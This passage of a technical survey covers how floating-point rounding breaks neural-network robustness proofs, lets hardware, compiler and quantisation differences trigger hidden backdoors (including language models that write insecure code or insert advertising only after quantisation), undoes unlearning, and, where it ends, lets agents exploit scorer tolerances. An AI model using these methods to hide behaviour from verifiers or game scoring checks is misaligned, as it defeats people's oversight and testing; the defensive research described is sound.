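The VeXact researchers go further, writing that the optimiser "exploits numerical artifacts" in the trainer. In their view, some updates improve the trainer's probabilities without improving the text that the sampler generates. In the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics problems, they found that 17.3% of the token probabilities moved in the wrong direction, for example down after a good answer, compared with none when the sampler and trainer used identical arithmetic.

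This shows that many updates don't have their intended effect, but it doesn't show that the policy benefits from rounding error. The reward comes from text that the sampler wrote, so an error in the trainer's probabilities can't raise it directly. In the failed runs the reward fell, whereas a numerical exploit would have raised it. An error in the trainer's probabilities could improve the trainer's objective, which depends on them. But gradient descent can't steer the policy toward such errors, because automatic differentiation doesn't account for rounding.

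There is better evidence that training can make the mismatch grow. Qi and colleagues found that before a collapse, some tokens had a probability close to 1 in one program and close to 0 in the other. They suspect a bias in the optimisation but haven't confirmed it. One possible mechanism starts with a token whose probability is 50% in the sampler and 1% in the trainer. The sampler writes it often, and whenever the answer is wrong, the trainer lowers its probability further. If the sampler's probability falls more slowly, the gap widens. *TRIAGE* (2026) explains that the probability ratio measures how far apart the two programs' probabilities are, but not whether the next update will separate them further.

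A policy could still exploit the sampler's rounding. The sampler generates all the rewarded text, so the weights may adapt to its arithmetic, as they did in Tom 7's staircase networks. As with those networks, researchers could test this by reducing the rounding. If a model saved before training collapsed was exploiting rounding, it should score worse in float32 than in the original sampler; otherwise, it should score about the same.

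A second experiment could show whether the pattern of rounding errors matters. Researchers would start with a sampler and trainer that agree exactly, then add fresh random errors to the sampler's probabilities, as large and as unevenly distributed as the real ones. If training still collapsed in the same way, the size of the errors would be enough to explain the failure. If it collapsed only with real, repeatable rounding errors, training would have to be building on their pattern, and researchers would next check whether any score rose as a result.

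## Robustness proofs that fail in floating-point arithmetic

A robustness verifier is a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input can alter a neural network's answer. Most verifiers analyse the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but in practice the network rounds its results. Researchers have exploited this difference to break proved guarantees and to build networks that pass verification despite a hidden fault.

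### What a verifier proves

A robustness claim concerns one input, x, a distance, ε, and the margin, which here is the chosen label's lead over the highest other score:

for every input within ε of x, the label chosen for x still has a positive margin.

Some verifiers measure distance by the largest change to any one pixel, and others by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under the first measure, if pixel values range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the claim for one handwritten digit covers every image in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.1. There are too many of these images to test individually, so a verifier looks for a lower limit on the margin across the whole region.

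A complete verifier either proves the claim or finds an input that breaks it. MIPVerify, for example, translates the network into linear equations and yes-or-no choices, then uses a commercial solver to find the lowest margin, which can be very slow. An incomplete verifier calculates a looser lower bound on the margin and sometimes reaches no verdict. If the lowest margin is 0.2 but the verifier can only show that it is above −0.1, it cannot prove that the network is robust, even though it is.

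Both kinds of verifier are supposed to be sound, meaning they never certify a false claim. Rounding in either the network or the verifier can break this guarantee. Suppose a network's lowest margin is 0.0000003 in exact arithmetic, but rounding shifts its scores by up to 0.000001 when it runs. The proof is correct for exact arithmetic, but the running network may choose another label. The verifier's own calculations can also round a negative margin up to a positive one.

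Such mistakes are easy to miss. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out that the benchmarks used in verification competitions lack known answers. If no verifier can find a counterexample, a verdict of "robust" is hard to check.

### Searching at the edge of a proof

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify using two small networks they had trained to resist adversarial changes. MIPVerify could certify 94.63% of MNIST test images against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 44.73% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 2/255. The solver used float64 and the networks used float32.

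Their method looks for images that the verifier only just certifies:

1. Darken a test image by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. Adjust the factor until the verifier certifies the image but would reject it if the factor were a ten-millionth smaller.
2. Use the verifier to find the image within ε of the darkened one that has nearly the lowest margin.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of that image. Keep each change that lowers the computed margin, and stay within ε throughout.

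The third step works because float32 scores change irregularly at this scale. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the scores jumped up and down. No unit in the network had switched on or off, so in exact arithmetic the scores would have followed a straight line.

The researchers took 32 certified images from each dataset and ran the networks with five different routines for convolution, the operation that applies one small set of weights across an image. The routines round differently, so each needed its own search. The table shows how many of the 32 images led to a false certificate:

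| Convolution routine | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication on a CPU | 2 | 16 |
| Default CPU routine | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication on a GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication on a GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd on a GPU | 7 | 25 |

In total, 82 of the 320 attempts succeeded, and 32 of those used the Winograd routine, which is faster but has larger rounding errors. The failures started from images whose margins were still too large, either because the verifier had run out of time or because its arithmetic differed from the network's. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting margin was below 0.00000083. In 18 of them, the running network already gave the wrong label before the third step began.

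The successful images can differ from the darkened ones by the full 0.1 or 2/255 per pixel. Rounding accounts only for the last small change needed to cross the boundary.

### A network that misleads an incomplete verifier

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove such small margins positive. Since the darkened images produced no false certificates, Jia and Rinard built a network designed to make CROWN certify incorrectly.

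All the hidden units except the last are always switched on, so their layers are linear in exact arithmetic. CROWN merges such layers into one to save time, which changes the rounding. Tom 7 merged layers in the same way to remove the rounding from his digit classifiers.

The last hidden unit, u, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Jia and Rinard chose its bias so that its highest possible input in the region was exactly 0. The network's score for the first label is u, and its score for the second is the constant 0.0000001. In exact arithmetic, u is 0 throughout the region, so the network always picks the second label, and CROWN certifies it. When the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, rounding can raise u above 0.0000001, which makes the network pick the first label. Jia and Rinard found inputs that caused this for all five convolution routines.

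Scores this small might make an inspector suspicious. A designer could multiply them by 10 million and clip the results to between −2 and 2, so that the rounding error looks like a confident answer. Splitting the multiplication across several layers that each multiply by 10 would hide the large factor.

### A backdoor hidden by absorption

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used absorption to hide a much larger change in behaviour. They added a backdoor to a digit classifier. When the top-left pixel of an image is brighter than 0.05, one unit adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and a bias of 1. The running network adds the bias last and gets 1, which turns on the backdoor and moves every prediction up by one digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. Float64 numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so a solver that combines the numbers in another order can lose the 1 and treat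 the backdoor as permanently off.

Brightening the top-left pixel by slightly more than 0.05 activates the backdoor. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so the backdoor left the test accuracy at 98.11%. MIPVerify calculated that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause 4.38% of the test images to be misclassified, the same figure as for the original network. The correct figure was 100%, because changes of that size can activate the backdoor in every image.

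The weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, but an attacker can spread it over many layers. With 20 layers, typical weights of about 6.5 multiply to 2⁵⁴, which is large enough to absorb the 1. Zombori and colleagues tested a simpler version of the switch disguised this way. With each of the three solvers they tried, it misled MIPVerify in more than 92% of cases when the product was 2⁵⁴, and in every case when the product was larger.

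Their defence changes every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two huge weights then no longer cancel, and the difference between them is typically tens of millions, far more than the bias of 1. If the difference is negative, the backdoor never activates. If it is positive, the backdoor still works but no longer depends on the 1 being lost to rounding, so the verifier can detect it. In one such network, verification exposed the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images, and the random changes did not reduce accuracy.

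The defence requires little computation, but it addresses only this attack. Running the verifier at higher precision wouldn't be enough either, because an attacker could reverse the design so that the bad behaviour appears only when the deployed network makes a rounding error that the more precise verifier avoids.

### When the order of addition is unknown

Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors can be wrong about a deployed network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes backdoors by Szász and colleagues in which the trigger is a feature of the computing environment, such as its order of addition or its precision, so the input needs no special pattern. The same weights can behave properly on the test machine and maliciously on another.

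The sum from the previous example shows why careful arithmetic doesn't prevent this. Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic and adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1 in that order. No step needs rounding, so it gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for the exact sum. If the processor running the deployed network starts by adding 10¹⁷ and 1, its total is 0, which lies outside the interval.

A verifier could reproduce the processor's order of addition if that order were known. Hwang and colleagues' provably robust networks, for example, rely on adding every sum from left to right. But a model's owner may move it to new hardware after verification, where the order may differ, and there are too many possible orders to check separately. Ten numbers can be grouped into successive additions in about 34 million ways, and one unit in a network may add hundreds.

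An error limit that holds for every order avoids this problem. If a unit adds n products w₁z₁ to wₙzₙ, and neither overflow nor underflow occurs, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|),

where u is 2⁻ᵖ for a format with p digits of precision. For the backdoor's three numbers in float64, the limit is about 67. The verifier then knows only that the result lies between about −66 and 68, and it can't certify a network whose label depends on the difference between 0 and 1.

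This limit applies to programs that multiply and add the numbers directly. The Winograd routine transforms the numbers first, so it needs a separate analysis. Hardware that uses lower precision or flushes small results to zero also needs one. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state exactly which implementations their results cover.

Another solution is to make every order of summation give the same result. Suppose a designer restricts the weights and inputs of a layer to multiples of 0.1, so that every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 0.01. If the rounding error never exceeds 0.001, a computed sum of 0.3504 must have an exact value of 0.35, and the program can correct it before the next layer. Jia and Rinard propose this kind of quantisation as a way to make verification both sound and complete, although they note that robust training for such networks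 has been studied less.

### Correcting a Lipschitz certificate

CROWN's looser limits protected it from the darkened images, so one might expect an even looser method to be safe from rounding. A Lipschitz constant, L, limits how quickly a network's margin can change. If an input moves by a distance d, the margin changes by at most L × d. The certifier therefore checks whether

margin at x > L × ε.

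If the margin is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the certifier accepts the input. Many such certifiers use the same L for every input, so the bound is usually larger than the real fall. The check takes only milliseconds.

Murray tested Tobler and colleagues' certifier, which had a formal proof of correctness and calculated with exact fractions. It made no rounding errors, but its proof assumed that the network made none either. Murray found 30 false certificates for each of three float32 networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. In each case, two inputs received different labels although the certifier had ruled this out.

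The inputs in each pair were between 0.00000004 and 0.000002 apart, while the standard distances for these networks range from 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then searched at the standard distances, using unaltered test images and 8-bit pixel values, and found no false certificates.

That changed when Murray altered the weights. In the MNIST network, this meant adding 1,000,000 to the bias of each unit in the last hidden layer and changing the output layer's biases to cancel the effect. Near 1,000,000, float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a hidden value of 0.3 becomes 0.3125 after the program adds a million and subtracts it again. The sums in the output layer add further errors. The Lipschitz constants don't depend on the biases, so the certifier could not detect the difference.

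The altered network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images as robust at a distance of 0.3, and Murray's search refuted 24 of those certificates. Similar changes to the other two networks led to 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5% of the certified images) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher, since the search could have missed some.

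A larger L would not solve the problem. Rounding can make the margin jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical, so no constant limits its rate of change. Murray's corrected condition subtracts the possible rounding errors separately:

computed margin at x − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The proof compares the computed margin at x with the computed margin at a nearby input in three steps:

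1. Rounding changes the margin at x by at most E₁, which gives a lower limit on the exact margin there.
2. Moving to any input within ε lowers the exact margin by at most L × ε.
3. Rounding changes the margin at the new input by at most E₂.

In the earlier example, the certifier would accept the input only if E₁ and E₂ added up to less than 0.5. It calculates both limits layer by layer, multiplying the error so far by the most that each layer can amplify it, then adding that layer's own rounding error. It also checks that no input in the region can cause an overflow.

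The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. The cost is that it also rejects some inputs that are really robust. The table gives the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier accepts, all in float32:

| Dataset | Ignoring the network's rounding | Including it | Including it, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
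| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 kinds of character | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 kinds of character | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The last column comes from also running each network in float64, which measures the rounding error at the test input and how large the numbers inside the network become. The certifier can then replace some worst-case limits with tighter ones.

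CIFAR-10 loses by far the most because rounding errors take up more of its margin. These errors grow with the size of the numbers. CIFAR-10 images contain more numbers, and their overall magnitude is about 207 times the certified distance, compared with 35 times for the EMNIST network for 62 kinds of character. That EMNIST network has the same architecture but loses less than one percentage point, so network size does not explain the difference. In float16, the limits become so loose that the certifier accepts no inputs.

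Other sound verifiers can certify even less. ERAN, an earlier tool that also accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks in its standard float32 mode. Murray's theory has a computer-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not, so a bug in that program could still produce a false certificate.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are too large for most other methods. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that label, the certified distance is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share p of its area. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the distance is about 1.16.

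The proof for randomized smoothing relies on the noisy copies of two similar inputs being hard to tell apart. In floating point, the last digits of a copy can reveal which input it came from. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that returns 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, where a = 210/255, and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1.

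A version with three significant digits shows how it works. Let a be 0.824:

- Adding noise of −0.812 to a gives 0.012. Subtracting a and adding it back returns 0.012, so the classifier returns 1.
- Adding noise of 0.0123 to 0 gives 0.0123. Subtracting a gives −0.812 after rounding, and adding it back gives 0.012. The last digit has gone, so the classifier returns 0.

At full precision, almost all noisy copies of a got the label 1, and smoothing certified that label within a distance of 1.26. But only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 got the label 1, so the smoothed classifier gives 0 a different label, although 0 is only 0.82 from a. Voráček and Hein extended the construction to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which they divided into two classes. The resulting classifier had a certified accuracy of 100% at a distance of 3, but every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

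Their remedy draws each noisy pixel directly from a list of whole-number brightness levels, with probabilities calculated to high precision, instead of adding noise to a stored pixel. On CIFAR-10, this raised certification time from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds per image. For the ordinary networks they tested, certified accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, so there was little sign that rounding had been inflating it.

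Differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise to published results, has the same weakness. Voráček and Hein cite 2012 work by Mironov in which the last digits of the noisy numbers leaked information that, in theory, the noise would hide. Developers have since revised the standard methods to account for rounding.

### Ordinary networks and untrusted ones

Many of these failures require a network deliberately constructed to produce them or an input at the very edge of the certified region. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for false certificates using unaltered test images and conventionally trained classifiers.

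The first test used 45 linear classifiers, each trained to tell two MNIST digits apart. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the exact distance from an image to the decision boundary. The attack moves the image straight towards the boundary by the computed distance, then tries 5,000 combinations of neighbouring floating-point values. It worked on 44 of the classifiers, for up to 23% of the images. In one case the certified distance was 333.6087764918925, and a slightly smaller change, 333.6087764918924, altered the label.

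Part of this success came from rounding errors in measuring the size of the change. When Jin and colleagues used interval arithmetic to make sure they didn't underestimate it, the attack worked on only 11 classifiers, for at most 0.16% of the images.

They also trained a neural network with 100 hidden units in the usual way. For each of 9,671 images, they found a change that altered the network's label, then used a solver-based verifier to check whether any change up to that size could alter it. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of the images (15.8%) as robust. Rounding may not explain all of these errors, because the solver's default settings allow a solution to break each constraint by up to a millionth.

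The same paper reports that attacks on randomised smoothing succeeded for up to 21% of the certified images. This evidence is weaker because much of the apparent failure could be sampling error. The rate fell to under 5% when the certifier used 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100.

Conventional training therefore doesn't rule out false certificates, but the violations found in conventionally trained float32 networks are too small to matter to most users. If an image is certified as safe up to a distance of 333.6, an error in the thirteenth decimal place makes no practical difference. A small safety margin, such as verifying robustness up to a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999, would probably have covered these cases.

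Jia and Rinard warn against relying on a fixed margin, as do Jin and colleagues. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose certified distance was wrong by about 1,000. The distance was more than 10¹⁶, so a margin of even a millionth of that would have been ample. But no reasonable margin would have caught the backdoor in the digit classifier, because only about half of the permitted change to one pixel was enough to trigger it.

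The risk from rounding therefore depends on who supplies the network. A developer who verifies an honestly trained float32 model faces little risk. A regulator or customer who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept someone else's model faces much more, because the supplier can choose the weights. Voráček and Hein compare this with the diesel scandal, in which carmakers programmed engines to recognise an emissions test. They sketch a classifier that would behave normally on most images but receive false certificates on a leaked test set.

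Low precision makes rounding a concern for honest developers too. The false certificates Murray found for ordinary networks in float16 involved distances of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in float32.

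## Models whose outputs change with precision or hardware

Robustness proofs fail when the running network differs from the one the verifier analysed. Two running copies of a network can also produce different outputs from the same weights and input, because they use different processors, software libraries or compilers, or because one uses a number format with fewer bits. These differences are usually too small to change the answer, but an optimiser can find inputs or weights for which they change it.

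### From the last digit to a different answer

Suppose a classifier has two labels, "cat" and "dog", and computes the lead of "cat" over "dog" in float16 as

1,000 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 1,000 − 0.25.

The exact lead is 0.15, so the output should be "cat". A processor that adds from left to right loses both small numbers to absorption, gets −0.25 and outputs "dog". One that adds 0.2 + 0.2 first then reaches 1,000.5, ends with a lead of 0.25 and outputs "cat".

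If the last number were −3, the two processors would get −3 and −2.5, and both would answer "dog". The rounding difference is 0.5 in both cases, but it changes the label only when the lead is smaller than 0.5. In general, if two machines compute leads that differ by at most d, they agree on the label whenever either lead is larger than d. In practice d is small. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports that processing an input in a batch instead of alone typically shifted the results of a bfloat16 matrix multiplication by about 0.001.

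In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) report that a classifier labelled a picture "shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348 on an Intel processor and 0.98742346 on an AMD one. They then used a search to alter the picture until the classifier labelled it "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011 on the Intel processor and "coat" with a confidence of 0.49999996 on the AMD one.

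Few ordinary inputs fall close enough to a decision boundary for a change in precision or hardware to alter the model's output. An optimiser can create such an input by modifying an ordinary one, or it can adjust the model's weights to move the boundary close to a chosen input.

### Differences between processors

Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 75 platforms, which differed in processor type, number of cores and memory. For the same model and image, the platforms produced up to 26 different sets of probabilities. The label rarely changed, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the differences.

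On ordinary processors, the differences came mainly from the order of addition, which depends on how many numbers the processor can add at once and how the software divides long sums among the cores. Across nine processor types, the number of distinct results fell from five with two cores to three with 16, because each core's share of the work became too small for the instructions that add the most numbers at once, which only some processors have.

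On graphics processors, the software timed several convolution algorithms before the first calculation and used the fastest. These algorithms round differently, and which one is fastest can depend on what else the machine is doing. One processor ran the same image through the same model 33 times and produced four different results. Horace He identified a different cause, changes in batch size, in language models.

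On a smaller set of ordinary processors, one model unexpectedly gave more distinct results in float32 (nine) than in float64 (four) or float16 (three). Float16 rounds away many small differences, but any that remain are at least as large as the gap between adjacent float16 values, which is 8,192 times wider than in float32.

A change of hardware can also change the precision without warning. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) examines AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. When AlphaFold 3 requests a float32 matrix multiplication without specifying a precision, Google's TPU chips use 8 binary digits, graphics processors use 11 and ordinary processors use 24. As the paper's title indicates, its top-ranked prediction can then change, even with the same random seed.

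### Inputs and weights placed near a boundary

Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, searched for images that a network labels differently depending on which library does its matrix arithmetic. They compared six widely used libraries, all in float32, and allowed only ordinary 8-bit pixel values. The table gives the share of starting images for which the search succeeded, with the range across pairs of libraries:

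| Dataset | Two CPU libraries | A CPU library and Nvidia's GPU library |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 27–44% | 100% |

Convolution probably explains the high rates in the last column. The CPU versions appear to share one convolution routine, so they differ only in the remaining layers, whereas the GPU version has its own. The Fashion MNIST network has no convolutions, and its rates barely depend on which two versions are compared.

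For most of these images, nearby images also produced disagreement. Around some CIFAR-10 images, the region of disagreement extended as far as 100,000 float32 values in each pixel. For a brightness just above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 0.006, or one and a half steps of an 8-bit image. Between CPU libraries, the regions rarely extended beyond 100 values.

Möller and colleagues propose adding a tiny amount of noise that depends on the image and a secret key. The same image always gets the same noise, so the classifier stays repeatable, but an attacker without the key can't precisely target the decision boundary. The attack's success rate fell to zero in most cases and to 0.69% for CPU libraries on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy. The defence makes the libraries' disagreement near the boundary harder to exploit but doesn't remove it.

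An attacker can exploit the difference more easily by changing the model's weights than by changing the image. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) used only Nvidia graphics processors, which also round differently from one another. A sum of squares that should equal 1 came to 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100, because the two chips group the additions differently.

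The researchers altered three image classifiers so that a chosen photograph would get different labels on two processors. In float32, this worked in at least 94% of attempts for every pair of processors except one, which gave identical results for one of the networks. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. Float32 was no safer in practice than the 16-bit formats. Its rounding differences are smaller, but an optimiser can compensate by moving the decision boundary closer to the photograph.

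In one network, a vision transformer, most of the difference between the A100 and H100 results arose in the first layer. In the other two, small differences accumulated over many layers until they happened to cross the boundary.

This behaviour is fragile under further training. A single step on ordinary images left it working in at most 6% of cases, and three steps in less than 1%, probably because training moves the boundary much further than the rounding difference does. Changing the batch size was an unreliable defence, and running the float32 models in mixed precision left between 10% and 25% of the backdoors working.

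### Changes introduced by compilation

A deep-learning compiler rewrites a model into faster instructions for a particular chip, often by merging operations. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1, which becomes 0.1x + 0.2. The two are equal in exact arithmetic, but when x = 1,000 and each step is rounded to three significant digits, the original gives 99.9 and the compiled version gives 100.

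Chen and colleagues compared models before and after compilation with three compilers, on 100 random test images each. The outputs changed by about a millionth or less, and no label changed. This is reassuring about typical images, but with a sample of 100, the true rate of changed labels could still be as high as 3%.

They then built image classifiers that passed the same kind of comparison but hid a backdoor. A small patch in the corner of an image had no effect before compilation, but afterwards it produced the attacker's chosen label for more than 96% of images in every test. The compiled and uncompiled models agreed on at least 99.9% of images without the patch, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the uncompiled models. The compilers had no bugs, but their different rounding moved a hidden value across the threshold of an activation function, and the later layers turned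 that small change into a different label.

The researchers also examined 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. In 31 of them, they found image patterns that reliably changed the label after compilation. They searched for images whose two highest scores were almost equal, and the patterns covered a large part of the image. Any classifier has a boundary where such images might exist, so this does not show that anyone tampered with the models or that ordinary photographs are affected.

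Further training was a weaker defence here than against the hardware backdoors. It reduced the patch's success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5% on three models, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean ones. *ProCerDCL* (2026) tests statistically whether the probability that a compiled model disagrees with its source stays within a chosen bound. The bound applies to the inputs sampled in the test, so it may not cover an attacker's secret patch.

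### Many weights, one rounded value

Quantisation changes a model much more than a new processor does, because it rounds the weights themselves. A simple 4-bit method divides the largest weight in a group by 8 to get a step size, then rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of that step. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25, and every weight between 12.5 and 37.5 becomes 25.

- Weights of 13 and 37 are far apart, but both become 25.
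- Weights of 12 and 13 are close together, but they become 0 and 25.

Two models can therefore behave differently at full precision and become identical after quantisation. Two nearly identical models can also become different.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, showed that an attacker could use this to publish a language model that behaves well until a user quantises it. The quantised weights contain the bad behaviour. The full-precision weights also contain corrections that suppress it, but these are too small to survive rounding. The table gives results for three common quantisation methods, two of them 4-bit and one 8-bit:

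| Model and measure | Full precision | After quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b, secure code | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
| Phi-2, secure code | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |
| Gemma-2b, harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 25.9–39.1% |
| Gemma-2b, answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 65.9–74.7% |

At full precision, both coding models wrote secure code more often than the original models, which would make them attractive to users. Their scores on general tests changed much less than their behaviour, so users would not have detected the attack from a leaderboard. Safety training did not prevent it. After quantisation, a safety-trained version of Phi-3 mentioned McDonald's in up to 72% of its answers.

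Adding random noise to the weights before quantisation can move them across rounding boundaries and disrupt the hidden behaviour. On Phi-2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code in the 8-bit model from 18.5% to 97.5% and left its programming ability intact. A tenth as much noise raised the share to only 32.6%, while ten times as much reduced the full-precision model's score on a programming test from 48.7% to 9.8%.

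Egashira and colleagues recommend testing the quantised version before use and keeping weights small during training, because the rounding step shrinks with the largest weight. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and left out quantisation methods that choose the rounded weights by optimisation. A follow-up, *Mind the Gap* (2025), extends the attack to GGUF, a file format that many people use to run models on their own computers. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) finds the same weakness in translation models and also recommends testing the final deployed version.

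Later defences try to repair a model without knowing what the attacker has hidden. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) treats the change quantisation makes to a model as a harmful skill, and corrects the weights to remove it. In tests on attacked coding models, the share of secure code had fallen as low as 2.7%, and the correction often raised it above the level of the original full-precision model. *ReQOR* (2026) compares the model's internal calculations on harmless inputs before and after quantisation and repairs the differences, so it does not need examples of the attack, which a defender is unlikely to have.

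### Unlearned text that returns

Rounding can remove corrections that a developer wanted to keep. For example, developers sometimes need a language model to forget private or copyrighted text. Retraining it from scratch would be expensive, so unlearning methods adjust the finished model instead. They usually make very small changes, with learning rates of 0.00001 or less, to avoid damaging its other abilities.

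Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantisation can undo unlearning. Across unlearning methods that protect a model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. The next table shows how closely models reproduced passages from the Harry Potter books, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gradient ascent makes the unwanted text less likely, and preference optimisation treats it as an example of a bad answer.

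| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original on other text | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Preference optimisation, kept close to the original on other text | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Preference optimisation, with training on other text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on other text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
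| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gradient ascent alone seems to have succeeded, but it also destroyed the model's knowledge of everything else in the test. As a control, the researchers quantised a model that had never been trained on the books. Its score fell from 14.3 to 13.6, so 4-bit rounding does not raise the score by itself.

Their explanation is that the changes made by unlearning are smaller than the rounding step. Suppose the largest weight is again 200, and unlearning moves another weight from 30 to 34. In 4 bits both values round to 25, so quantisation erases the change. In 8 bits the step is about 1.6, and they round to 29.7 and 34.4. As with the bfloat16 updates in reinforcement learning, a small change survives only if the weight lies near a rounding boundary. If the weights are spread evenly, a change of 1 has a 4% chance of altering the 4-bit value and a 64% chance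 of altering the 8-bit value.

On a set of news articles, two more sophisticated 4-bit methods, which use sample text to reduce the damage from rounding, restored about as much unwanted knowledge as simple rounding did.

Zhang and colleagues propose larger updates, limited to the parts of the model most involved in producing the unwanted text. For the first unlearning method in the table, this reduced the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4. The side effects varied, and with one method the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. The results also depended heavily on the settings.

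Researchers have since confirmed the problem and looked for gentler remedies. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) finds the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, with much more damage at 4 bits than at 8, and proposes training small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that unlearning with its method largely survives 4-bit quantisation. The unlearned model's score stayed at about 0.9 on the Harry Potter test and rose from 1.1 to 5.8 on the news articles, far below the quantised model's 46.4 before unlearning. Its score for answering questions about the articles rose more, from 19.4 to 28.8, but a quantised model that had never trained on them scored 35.4.

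Rounding causes the unlearned text to return. This is a failure rather than a numerical exploit, because no search selected for it, although someone who wanted the text back could recover it just by quantising the model.

### What happens in deployed systems

Accidental differences are well documented in software that people use. *Ekka* (2026) analyses 70 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. About 19% came from numerical precision alone, with no mistake in the program's logic. Users had to notice and report these errors, so the figure doesn't measure how often precision changes an answer.

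Smaller differences usually go unnoticed. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's scores for the next token can identify the hardware and software that produced them, although the text typically looks the same. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) observes that in medical image analysis, too, such a difference matters only when two answers are close.

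Researchers have demonstrated deliberate attacks with models they built themselves, but this does not show that anyone has used such attacks against the public. A lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no one has, because the malicious models are designed to pass tests at their original precision or on other hardware. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues noted that Hugging Face and similar sites did not check how models behaved after quantisation.

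Intent is hard to infer from a model's behaviour. Accidental rounding differences should mostly affect close decisions, and in no particular direction. A fall in secure code from 83% to 3%, while other scores barely change, looks much more like an attack. But the unlearning experiments produced a change almost as large and specific, even though the developers were trying to make the model safer.

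## Search programs and coding agents that exploit numerical tolerances

Correct programs can round differently on different processors, so an automatic scorer can't require an answer to match the expected one to the last digit. Most scorers instead accept any answer within a tolerance. Some wrong answers also fall within that tolerance, and a search for high scores can find them.

### The band of accepted errors

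Scorers often compare an output y with a reference value r by checking whether

|y − r| ≤ a + b × |r|,

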